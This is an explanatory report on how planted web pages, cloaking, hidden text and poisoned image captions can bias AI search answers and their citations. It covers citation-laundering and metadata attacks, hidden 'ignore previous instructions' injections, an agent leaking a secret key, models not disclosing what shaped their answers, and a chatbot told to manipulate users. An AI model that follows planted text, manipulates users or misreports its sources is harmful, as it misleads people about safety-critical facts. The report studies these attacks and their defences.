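| Does the text read oddly? | Clear, fluent prose | No |
| Does the page contain the claim in the answer? | Yes, nearly word for word | No |
| Who is behind the page? | A review site that accepts articles from outsiders | No, but it gives him a reason to doubt |
| What do others say about the combination? | The regulator's warning (A) and the pharmacy's advice to ask first (B) | Yes, if he believes the warning |

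He can do the first two checks without leaving the page, and D passes both. Most empirical research on reading sources concerns the second check, which here confirms only that the AI repeated D accurately.

Looking up the site takes a little longer and gives a less definite result, because many honest pages appear on sites that accept contributions, and the site may have a good reputation for its other reviews. A reader who finds that the author sells marrowleaf has a much stronger reason to distrust the page.

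Searching for the combination is the check most likely to work, if he words the query neutrally. A search for "Dravolin marrowleaf interaction" should bring up the regulator's leaflet, while "new studies marrowleaf safe with Dravolin" repeats the seller's wording and may bring up more of the seller's articles.

Once he has found the leaflet, he has to choose between an official warning and a page that calls such warnings outdated. He can check the leaflet's date and look for the studies that D mentions. If D names no studies, or he can't find them outside pages promoting marrowleaf, he should believe the leaflet. All this might take him five or ten minutes, much longer than the two minutes or so that people spent on a question when they opened a link in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

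The order of these checks changes if the attacker edits the hospital pharmacy's page instead of planting an article. Suppose B now lists the combination as harmless and the AI cites it. Looking up the publisher would reassure him, because the hospital is real and deserves its reputation. Only searching for the combination could still help, by turning up a leaflet that contradicts the hospital's page. He would then have two respectable sources that conflict and no easy way to tell which one someone had tampered with, so he would need to ask a pharmacist.

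## Does the citation name the document that shaped the answer?

All of those checks begin with a page the AI cited and assume the claim came from that page. It may not have, because a document can support a statement without having influenced it.

Wallat and colleagues call one form of unfaithful citation "post-rationalisation". The model produces an answer from what it learned in training, for example that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then searches for a document that matches.

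The reader loses nothing with a fact like this. But when somebody has planted a document, the citation is usually the only clue on the screen to the claim's source.

### How often the citation and the origin differ

In work presented at a conference in July 2025, Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave the model 1,444 real questions, with five passages for each. After the model answered with citations, they copied a short cited phrase from the answer to the end of a different passage and asked again. In one case, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage and two others for the statement that Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films.

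The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else, and 57% when the passage was relevant but uncited. The paper's summary concludes that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which is too strong. The 57% measures how often the model cited a passage that had been altered to attract a citation, and the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be much lower. The researchers also left out cases where the original phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. Counting those cases lowers the 57% to 39% (273 of 702).

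Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and required exactly one citation per sentence. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements when questions were based on Wikipedia, depending on the dataset, and for 3% when they were based on other web text. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman episode, and the model cited the plot summary instead.

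Part of the gap between the two experiments may come from the citation format. Command-R+ could add the altered passage to a list of citations, while Qwen had to drop a good citation to make room for it. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the altered one, since it does contain the words.

They ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. This makes sense, because the rewards did not depend on the citations.

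Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They picked a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of claims, depending on which of six small models they tested. The four largest models put a citation on 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, roughly as often as on the claims they took from the passages.

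The rate also depends on how believable the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 4.6% of claims when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, and for 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of unfaithful citation.

For manipulation, the more worrying result is that the models often accepted the false value. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B answered June 29, 1967, and faithfully cited the altered passages it had used. In 191 of the 220 cases (87%) where the model could state the correct value without any documents, it still followed the altered passages. Training a model to rely more closely on its documents could therefore make it easier to mislead. Somewhat encouragingly, in about a quarter of cases the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, repeated the false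 value but added a warning that the source looked wrong.

Van Dort and Heuss found further evidence that citing is partly separate from answering. When they amplified the components of Llama-3.1-8B that influence citation, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct.

All these models are small or a few years old. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that are more advanced, including GPT-5.5, but with suggestions from the user instead of retrieved passages. The researchers asked each model to end its answer by naming any information it had relied on. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven models named it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also named the suggestion in 65% of cases where the suggestion had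 made no difference. Models may report their use of retrieved passages more accurately, since developers train them to cite documents. Still, the results give little reason to assume that newer models can identify, or will disclose, what shaped their answers.

### Removing one passage at a time

A developer can test which passages shaped an answer by removing them one at a time. The system generates an answer from all the passages, then generates it again without one of them, keeping everything else unchanged. If a statement disappears, it probably depended on the missing passage. The system then puts that passage back and removes the next one.

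For the biased Dravolin answer, the results might look like this.

| Passage removed | "Marrowleaf is safe to take with Dravolin" | "Marrowleaf is a herbal sleep supplement" |
|---|---|---|
| A (regulator's leaflet) | Stays | Stays |
| B (hospital pharmacy) | Stays | Stays |
| C (health encyclopedia) | Stays | Stays |
| D (planted review) | Disappears, and the answer now warns against the combination | Stays |
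| E (patient forum) | Stays | Stays |

The safety claim depends on D, so the link to D is faithful. The description of marrowleaf stays in the answer whichever passage is removed, even C, the page cited for it. The model may have learned the description in training or found it in several passages.

For the link to D, the test only confirms that the AI correctly cited a bad page. The test is more useful when the answer cites one page but depends on another.

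The test can miss a planted passage when another passage makes the same claim. Suppose the marrowleaf seller has published a second article, which takes E's place in the top five. Removing either D or the second article leaves the other to support the claim, so the claim stays in the answer and the test flags neither article.

*Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) proposes grouping passages that mean the same thing and removing each group together. This works if the software recognises that the passages match. Testing every combination of passages would avoid the need for grouping, but it takes 31 reruns for five passages (2⁵ − 1) and 1,023 for ten. An attacker who bought a batch of posts from a vendor like the one Liu and colleagues hired could defeat the simple version of the test without knowing the test existed.

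Repetition makes it harder to tell which part of a page an answer depended on, even when the page is honest. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a set of test questions whose makers had looked for that part by hiding pieces of the page one at a time. They discarded unclear cases, keeping 68% of the questions whose answer appeared in one place but only 37% (11 of 30) of those whose answer appeared again elsewhere.

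Random variation can make an irrelevant passage look important. Suppose a claim drops out of one answer in ten by chance. If a developer removes each of four irrelevant passages in turn and reruns the question once each time, the chance that at least one passage seems to matter is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by generating four answers without each piece of information. They called the information influential only if at most one of the four still matched the answer it pointed to. Under the same rule for passages, a claim would have to disappear from at least three of the four reruns, and the 34% would fall to about 1.5%.

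What counts as a change also matters. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which a model received ten documents and cited exactly the two it should have. Removing one of those two made little difference, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed either the answer or the list of citations. If a test counts every small change, it will find that nearly every document shaped the answer, so it should check whether a particular claim remains.

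Rerunning the model four times for each of five passages means generating 20 extra answers to a single question. That much computation might be acceptable for investigating a complaint about medical advice, but hardly for every web search. Abbas and colleagues tried a method that needs only two passes through the model, comparing its confidence in a claim with and without the documents. Even at the method's best, most of the claims it flagged as coming from memory had actually come from the documents.

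### Crediting a false claim to a trusted page

Citation laundering exploits this gap between citation and origin. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which each question comes with three sources, one of them controlled by the attacker. The attacker tries to make the model give a chosen false answer and credit it to one of the other two, a trusted source on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim. The attacker can't alter the other sources, which still contain the evidence for the correct answer.

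Guo tested six small open-weight models on 100 questions from each of two public datasets, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. In the main version of the attack, the planted text read like an encyclopedia entry and gave the model no instructions. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, and how often they gave it with a citation to the trusted source.

| Model | MultiModalQA: false answer | MultiModalQA: false answer citing the trusted source | HotpotQA: false answer | HotpotQA: false answer citing the trusted source | HotpotQA: the same, with no attack |
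|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85% | 64% | 73% | 49% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 30% | 76% | 38% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88% | 27% | 76% | 42% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 68% | 13% | 58% | 23% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 9% | 70% | 19% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0% | 1% |

Getting a model to state something false was much easier than controlling what it cited. Some models gave the chosen false answer and cited the trusted source even without an attack, so the last column also matters. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the attack raised the rate of doing both by only 6 percentage points. On MultiModalQA, no model did both more than 3% of the time without an attack.

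When the planted text contained explicit instructions on what to answer and which source to cite, Gemma followed both in 84% of cases on MultiModalQA. Commercial systems may follow such instructions less often, but Guo didn't test any.

Guo concludes that models that cite more readily are more vulnerable. Qwen2-VL-2B fits this, since it hardly ever wrote a citation and was immune, but the other models follow the pattern only loosely. In MultiModalQA tests without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source in 60% of its answers and Gemma in 36%, yet the main attack worked far better on Gemma.

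Guo also writes in the paper's summary that the planted source drove the answer "in every measured case", but this holds only for some simpler versions of the attack. For the main version, Guo examined the 13 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B that gave the false claim and cited the trusted source. The planted source had the most influence in five of them, and the trusted source had the most in seven. Under Guo's strict definition, only those five count as laundering, so it succeeded for 5% of questions instead of 13%. The higher figure matters more to a reader, because in all 13 cases the reader sees a false claim credited to a page that doesn't contain it.

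### What the checks caught

One common filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because crude planted text tends to be unusual. It separated the simplest planted texts from clean ones, but planted texts written in an encyclopedia style scored almost normally.

Guo also had a separate language model check whether each cited source supported the claim. This check rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers (85%), but it also rejected 29 of 49 cited answers (59%) when there was no attack. Many of these false alarms came from sentences that only named a source, with no claim to check.

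A laundered citation by definition fails to support its claim, so a support checker with fewer false alarms could catch many of them. Guo's argument that support checking can't solve the problem because it looks only at the cited source therefore seems too pessimistic. However, the standard checking programs that Abbas and colleagues tried did no better than chance at identifying claims from memory, even when the cited passages had been altered and contradicted those claims.

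Checking whether a citation supports the answer does not remove the planted text. If a system replaces a rejected citation with the best-matching passage, it will probably choose the planted page, because that page contains the claim. The false answer would then pass the check.

Guo's own defence adapts the remove-one-passage test. Let *P* be the probabilities that the model gives to the words of its answer when it has every source, and let *P*₋ᵢ be those probabilities without source *i*. The influence of source *i* is

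Δᵢ = KL(*P* ‖ *P*₋ᵢ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The defence then calculates

gap = largest Δ of any source − Δ of the cited source.

The gap is zero when the cited source had the most influence. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the system removes the most influential source and writes a new answer.

| Result for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA | Planted text with instructions | Planted text without instructions |
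|---|---|---|
| Laundered answers caught | 77% (10 of 13) | 46% (6 of 13) |
| Other cited answers flagged | 6% | 15% |
| Laundered answers before the defence | 13% | 13% |
| Laundered answers after the defence | 3% | 7% |

With only 13 laundered answers, the true catch rate for the attack without instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 71%. The correct answer came back in roughly 40% of flagged cases. With three sources, the defence has to run the model four times instead of once, and it would have to run it six times for the five Dravolin passages.

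The defence worked much less well on models whose ordinary citations were already unfaithful. For Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, a threshold based on their normal answers caught nothing, while a stricter one wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of answers. Guo also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted the planted text. This raised laundering from 13% to 21% without the defence, and the defence only reduced it to 12%.

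### How a reader would see it

Suppose the marrowleaf seller succeeds, and the AI says the combination is safe and links to the regulator's leaflet. For the many readers who never click, this is worse than a link to D, because few sources are more reassuring than a regulator.

A reader who clicks is better off than with D, since the leaflet doesn't contain the claim and warns against the combination. The trusted sources in Guo's benchmark also contained evidence for the correct answer. The man with the Dravolin question would still have to read carefully, because the leaflet is about the right drug and mentions marrowleaf. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening an honest link often wasn't enough to correct the AI's mistake.

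If he noticed the contradiction, he would probably assume the AI had misread the leaflet. This is a guess, because Guo tested no human readers, but AI systems do make such mistakes without being manipulated, and nothing on the screen would point to D. His explanation would hardly affect his own safety, because he would now know about the interaction.

The wrong citation would matter for the next person who asked, because a complaint that the AI had misquoted the leaflet might lead the developer to adjust the model or the citation software and leave D in the search results. To find D, the developer would have to check all the retrieved pages, including the uncited ones, and work out which one caused the claim.

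### Captions and other hidden text

A citation can also lead to the right source without showing the reader what shaped the answer. Some RAG systems retrieve images together with metadata, such as captions and tags. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) tested an attack that changes only the metadata. News archives and online shops could be vulnerable if they control their images but let many people edit the descriptions.

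The experiments used 230 questions from MultiModalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, another collection of questions about images and text. They tested four programs for ranking the images and two older models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, for writing the answers. The highest success rate was 92%, but with a ranking program that had found the right image for only 15% of the MultiModalQA questions before the attack. With the other three programs, the attack succeeded 37% to 53% of the time on MultiModalQA and 52% to 67% on WebQA.

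Some of those successes probably had another cause. In one MultiModalQA test, the attack was counted as successful for 50% of questions, although the system retrieved the false caption for only 40%. The drop in correct answers is easier to interpret. On WebQA, the share of correct answers fell from 35–39% to 5–8% with those three ranking programs.

Rewording the questions barely weakened the attack. Software that compared each caption with its image didn't help either, because the false captions matched the images about as well as the true ones did.

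Edemacu and Shokri didn't study citations, but a reader could check a citation and still miss the false claim. If an AI system cited a picture of a Dravolin box, the man could open the link and find a genuine photograph of the right tablets. The false claim might be in a description that the page doesn't display.

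## Does the reader who clicks see the page the AI read?

An undisplayed caption is one reason a reader may not see what the AI read. Another is that a citation opens the page as the site serves it to that reader at that moment, which may differ from what the AI received.

Suppose the man who asked about Dravolin clicks the link to the supplement review site and sees an article on marrowleaf with no mention of Dravolin. The site may have sent the AI a different article, a practice called cloaking. The claim may be on the page in text that his browser doesn't display. Or somebody may have edited the page after the AI fetched it.

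In all three cases, as with a laundered citation, he would probably blame the AI. A developer who followed up his complaint by opening the link would find the same harmless article. This also weakens the argument that a few people who check can protect everyone else, because someone checking in a browser can't see the planted text.

### Serving the AI a different page

A site can often recognise an AI system because its requests include a name, such as "ChatGPT-User" when ChatGPT opens a page for a user. Spammers have long fooled search engines with cloaking, which means serving them a different page from the one people see, but people who clicked on the search result could at least see the deceptive page. People who read an AI answer see only what the AI wrote based on the page it was served.

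SPLX, which sells AI security, describes two of its own demonstrations in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). In one, the website of an invented designer showed people an ordinary portfolio but showed AI systems a profile calling her a saboteur. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the hostile version.

In the other test, Atlas ranked five invented job applicants. One applicant's page showed AI systems an inflated CV. She came first with 88 points out of 100, but last with 26 when Atlas was given the CV that people saw. The other four scores were identical in both rankings, so the inflated CV almost certainly made the difference. But SPLX published only one ranking for each version, and because the applicant was invented, Atlas could not have found anything else on the web that contradicted her page.

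*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a "parallel web" that only AI agents can see. On a small internal test site, people saw normal software documentation, while agents saw a page asking for a secret key. A coding tool revealed the key with all three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because the attack was designed to steal a secret, the test shows that agents can act on a page hidden from people but doesn't measure how often such a page would bias an answer.

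According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*, a website can't distinguish Atlas's agent from a person using Chrome, which seems to conflict with SPLX's result. Atlas might identify itself when it looks something up but not when its agent operates the browser, which would explain the difference.

The clearest real case is commercial. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that in 2026 Time began giving AI agents text-only copies of its pages, with advertisements written for the agents. Early buyers included Ally Bank. Jonah Goodhart, who runs the advertising company behind the system, told Digiday, "Maybe it's more important to influence the agent than even the human". Time labels the advertisements as sponsored, but the reader sees that label only if the AI repeats it. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next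 frontier* reports that The Register reproduced the finding.

Another check of Time's pages shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, first found, using a single test program, that Time blocked three AI fetchers, including ChatGPT's. But a different program that sent the same fetcher names received the pages and the advertisements.

### How common cloaking is

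Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, designed a comparison to avoid that kind of error. In October 2026 they requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, using the same software and connection each time and changing only the name declared in the request.

Pages also change on their own as headlines and advertisements rotate. The researchers loaded each page as Chrome before and after the other requests to measure how much it changed within a minute or two. They loaded it as Chrome a third time at a random point in between. There was no reason for a site to treat that visit differently, so any difference beyond normal change was a false alarm.

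This method wrongly flagged 0.9% of sites as altered, while simply comparing the text of two Chrome visits would have flagged 7.2%. The method found 97% of the differences that the researchers had planted on test pages.

Many of the 10,000 addresses were duplicates, didn't lead to ordinary web pages or refused Chrome too, so the results cover 4,705 sites.

| Name declared | Sites that refused | Sites that sent an altered page |
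|---|---|---|
| Chrome (false-alarm check) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on the remaining 74% of sites. Most of the altered pages probably had little to do with AI, since even an unknown bot received altered pages from 2.9% of sites. Many sites send programs a shorter or simpler version of the page.

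Only four sites sent AI systems text addressed to them without also sending it to browsers. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served a bank's sponsored text, which matches the reports about Time. The sponsored page comes closest to deception, but the researchers don't describe a false claim on any of the four sites.

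Instructions to AI are more common in files that anyone can open but few people read. About 17% of the sites that returned a page publish an "llms.txt" file, meant as a guide for AI systems. On about 70 sites, the file includes instructions on how to describe the site, which sources to prefer or which products to recommend. In tests with six models, leaving such an instruction in the file, rather than removing it, raised the share of answers consistent with it from 50% to 57%.

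The count of four may be too low. A language model sorted the AI-only text first, and people reviewed only what it marked as written for AI, sponsored or instructive, plus passages that mentioned subjects such as AI or sponsorship. A cloaked page that stated in ordinary prose that marrowleaf is safe with Dravolin might have passed as normal variation. The method also found only 42% of the smallest deletions in its test, and deleting "not" from a warning could be smaller still.

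The study also loaded only each site's homepage and up to two pages linked from it, so it could miss an article deep inside a site. One such article would be enough for a marrowleaf seller, who only needs to deceive people who ask one particular question. The low count is therefore reassuring about the average citation, but it is weak evidence about a question that somebody has targeted.

A better reason to expect cloaking to stay uncommon is that it requires control of the website, which a seller who posts on Reddit or a review site doesn't have. The seller could set up a site, but AI search systems might ignore it, as they ignored the blog that Liu and colleagues set up. Since few readers click anyway, planting a page that everyone can see is usually easier.

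### When sites turn the AI away

Refusals affected far more sites than altered pages did, but the 21% probably overstates how many sites refuse ChatGPT. Chen, Chen and Karray only imitated ChatGPT-User, and many sites reject requests that use an AI company's name but come from an unknown address. When the researchers tried Anthropic's real fetcher on 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, it retrieved 77%. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and it declined to open another 14%. They didn't run the same test with OpenAI's fetcher.

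They also measured how much the different pages changed answers. Six open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, summarised each page and answered a question about it. Another model judged whether the AI's version would give a user materially different information from a browser's version. Two browser visits to the same page produced such a difference in up to 25% of comparisons, so the researchers subtracted that rate.

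| What the AI received | Extra answers that changed materially |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 83 to 100 percentage points |
| A page with text missing | 61 to 78 points |
| A page with text replaced | 31 to 60 points |

When one site refuses a commercial assistant, the assistant can usually read others, so a refusal would probably change a full answer less than this test suggests. But it still matters which sites refuse. Among the popular sites, 29% of health sites and 26% of government sites refused the fetchers that assistants use, though the sample included only 66 health sites. If the regulator's and hospital's sites refuse the AI while the supplement review site allows it, passage D has less competition.

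### Text that a browser doesn't display

A page can also hide text by matching it to the background colour, placing it behind another element, or putting it in parts of the page that browsers never show. The reader's browser receives this text too, so the site doesn't have to recognise the AI.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They confirmed instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. They found about 15,400 instructions in total, counting cases from two other search tools, and 87% were invisible to people.

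Many of these tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or to expose bots filling in forms. Most weren't attempts to bias an answer, though roughly a tenth tried to improve somebody's reputation. In 5,200 tests, small models followed them 4.2% of the time and commercial models 0.6%.

Those rates apply to explicit instructions, which models increasingly learn to resist. A hidden sentence stating that marrowleaf is safe with Dravolin isn't an instruction and contains none of the phrases the researchers searched for. In most of the earlier experiments, the planted text also contained claims rather than instructions, and models often repeated it.

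Hidden text is common in innocent documents too. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found it in 3.4% of 142.7 million posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Companies that use RAG on their own files also encounter it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) found hidden text in 7% of a sample of Word documents, and speaker notes in 71% of presentations. A filter that treated all such text as suspicious would therefore raise many false alarms.

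The AI can also miss text that the reader sees. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) placed codes in test pages and asked AI services to report them. The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI couldn't read text that appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts. xAI's service also read only the first half megabyte of a page. If a hospital's site used a script to display its warning about marrowleaf, the man would see the warning but the AI wouldn't.

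### Pages that change after the AI reads them

AI services often answer from a saved copy of a page, and they share these copies between customers. Chen, Canini and colleagues edited their test pages and asked the services about them again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, but about 60% of its answers still used the old text after it had fetched the new version. Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more.

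The same thing happened on real sites. In a test of 90 homepages that change often, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old. In a separate test using public counters, Google's answers were almost always current.

If someone tampers with the hospital pharmacy's page and the hospital repairs it within the hour, an AI service might keep repeating the false version to many people for the rest of the day while linking to the corrected page. An attacker could also restore a page after the AI had read it, though the study didn't look for this. Honest sites often edit their pages, so a mismatch between an answer and its source is weak evidence of tampering.

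### Showing the reader what the AI read

The most direct remedy is to save the text the model received, with its URL and retrieval time, and let the reader open it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* already returns all three to developers. Chen, Canini and colleagues found no retrieval time in their results from OpenAI or xAI, and none of the services showed end users how old the copy of a page was.

One product, Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM), does show readers the stored text. It copies the text of web pages that a user adds as sources, as Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* explains. Clicking a citation takes the reader to the quoted passage in that copy, a feature that dates from 2023, according to Google's *What's new*. But this works only for sources in the user's notebook, so it doesn't help someone who asks an ordinary AI search service about Dravolin and follows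 a link to the live page.

A stored copy would preserve the evidence if a site later changed or removed the text, but it wouldn't show whether the claim was true. It could even make a cloaked page more convincing. The man now finds no mention of Dravolin on the live page, which gives him a reason to doubt the answer. If he saw only the stored copy, he would find the claim there. He would need to see both versions, with any hidden text made visible.

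Chen, Chen and Karray suggest that the AI service itself also fetch the page as a browser would and flag any text found only in the AI's copy. Most of the flagged differences would be harmless. By their measurements, about 216 sites sent ChatGPT-User an altered page, and at most four of those (under 2%) included text addressed to AI that browsers didn't get. The second request would also have to look like an ordinary visitor's, or the site might send the cloaked page both times. The comparison would miss hidden text, because it is in both copies.

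Zychlinski suggests removing hidden text before the model reads the page. This would often work, but finding out which text is visible can require running the page's scripts as a browser does. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page to finish loading before they checked what a person could see, which is far too slow for an answer that draws on dozens of pages.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems should identify themselves more clearly. Chen, Chen and Karray want them to sign their requests so that sites can verify who sent them. That would probably reduce refusals, but a dishonest site could also use the signature to decide when to serve its cloaked page. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary the traits that identify them, to blend in with human visitors. That would make cloaking harder, but honest sites would lose some control over who reads them.

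As a possible compromise, AI services could sign their normal requests while independent auditors visit the same pages the way ordinary readers do. The auditors would also need the text that the services received, or they could miss a site that shows different text only to verified AI systems. Chen, Chen and Karray could have missed such a site because their test with Anthropic's fetcher recorded whether a page arrived, but not whether its text matched what a browser received.

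## Which warnings and displays help people notice?

Saving the text that the AI read gives people more to check, but most people never open a source. Designers have therefore tried putting warnings in the answer or right beside it. A good warning makes people less likely to accept bad answers without making them reject good ones, so a test of a warning needs both good and bad answers.

No published experiment appears to have tested warnings on AI answers based on planted documents. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots instructed to manipulate people, models that made ordinary mistakes, and search results ranked in a biased order.

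### Naming the tactic during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, report a large effect from a chat interface called DISARM. In their study, 488 US adults asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they had no firm opinion about. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to push each person towards a harmful idea, such as taking big risks with money. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM.

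After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under every reply that used a manipulative tactic showed the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). People could click a reply to see the suspect phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its hidden aim.

Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how true a statement was on a scale from 0 to 100. People with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the idea the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with DISARM. People who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot less. Their belief in its good intentions averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 without the warnings.

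That loss of trust was warranted, because the chatbot was not honest. But the experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so it can't show what happens when a tag appears on good advice by mistake. It also can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the opening notice, which might have been enough to make people wary.

People using DISARM asked for sources or proof in only 21 of their 1,927 messages. About 40% of the messages showed no resistance, but perhaps a third of all messages came before the first warning, which could account for most of that 40%. When people pushed back, they often argued from logic or from their own circumstances. That can work for advice about their own money, but the man asking about Dravolin can't tell from experience how marrowleaf affects the drug.

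DISARM also had an advantage that a real product wouldn't, because its tags came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating which tactic and hidden aim it would use, if any. Smith and colleagues had also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but a language model's labels agreed with the researchers' labels barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

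With planted documents, even the model's plan would be little help. A model that repeats passage D has no goal of manipulating anyone, so the only reason given in its plan might be that D looked like the most recent source. D can also mislead without flattery or emotional pressure. To warn the man, a display would need to identify D as the source of the safety claim and detect that the regulator's leaflet contradicts it. Ideally, it would also identify the author as a seller of marrowleaf, but that fact may not appear anywhere on the page.

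### Colouring the doubtful parts

Highlighting can direct people to the exact words they should doubt. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting with a shopping task in which people chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The first experiment had no highlighting and included a car whose cargo space the AI tended to get wrong. On the question about that car, 47% of people with AI search chose correctly, compared with 93% of people with an ordinary search engine. Yet the two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable.

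In the second experiment, all 120 participants used AI search. One group saw plain answers. Another saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the red marks but not the green ones.

On the question where the AI tended to be wrong, 26% of people with plain answers chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw marks in both colours and 53% of those who saw only red marks. On the two questions where the AI was mostly right, accuracy stayed high in every group, so people who saw marks caught more errors without rejecting more correct answers. The marks didn't significantly lower ratings of the tool's reliability, although the drop with red marks alone was close to significant.

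The highlighting helped mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw highlighting and began by asking for a full comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up on the hard question, compared with 5 of 24 on the easier question before it.

But a second query usually brought up the right numbers because the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard question. Someone who asked again about Dravolin might just get passage D a second time.

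Highlighting did less well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment with about 400 people. They answered questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and then answered again. Some saw plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with the model's less probable words in red or pink, or with an argument that only implied the answer. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

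| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting led people to reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more correct advice, though that increase could be due to chance. The gap between how often they rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice barely widened, so most of the effect looks like general reluctance to follow the AI.

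The reminder did best, which is surprising because it was the same on right and wrong answers. It could have helped only by making people think harder about the advice. This evidence doesn't justify recommending reminders, however, because the same reminder didn't significantly improve people's choice of when to follow advice in a second task, where they estimated how many objects were in a picture.

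A 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, treats this experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour. That is an odd reading, since the simplest warning had its clearest effect on behaviour.

Highlighting can also raise trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted a model more when the interface coloured its whole answer by how factual each part seemed. But trust fell among those who had missed the errors in the version without highlighting, which is the effect a warning should have.

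### Saying how sure the AI is

Other displays rate the answer as a whole. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some people saw a label for high or low confidence, and others saw a percentage, icons for the sources, or a sentence about how far the sources agreed. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, that was five times too high.

The researchers varied the confidence label independently of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They rated right answers higher than wrong ones by almost the same amount, and the label's effect didn't depend on whether the answer was right. If every right answer were labeled high-confidence and every wrong answer low-confidence, people would rate the right answers only about 0.3 points higher.

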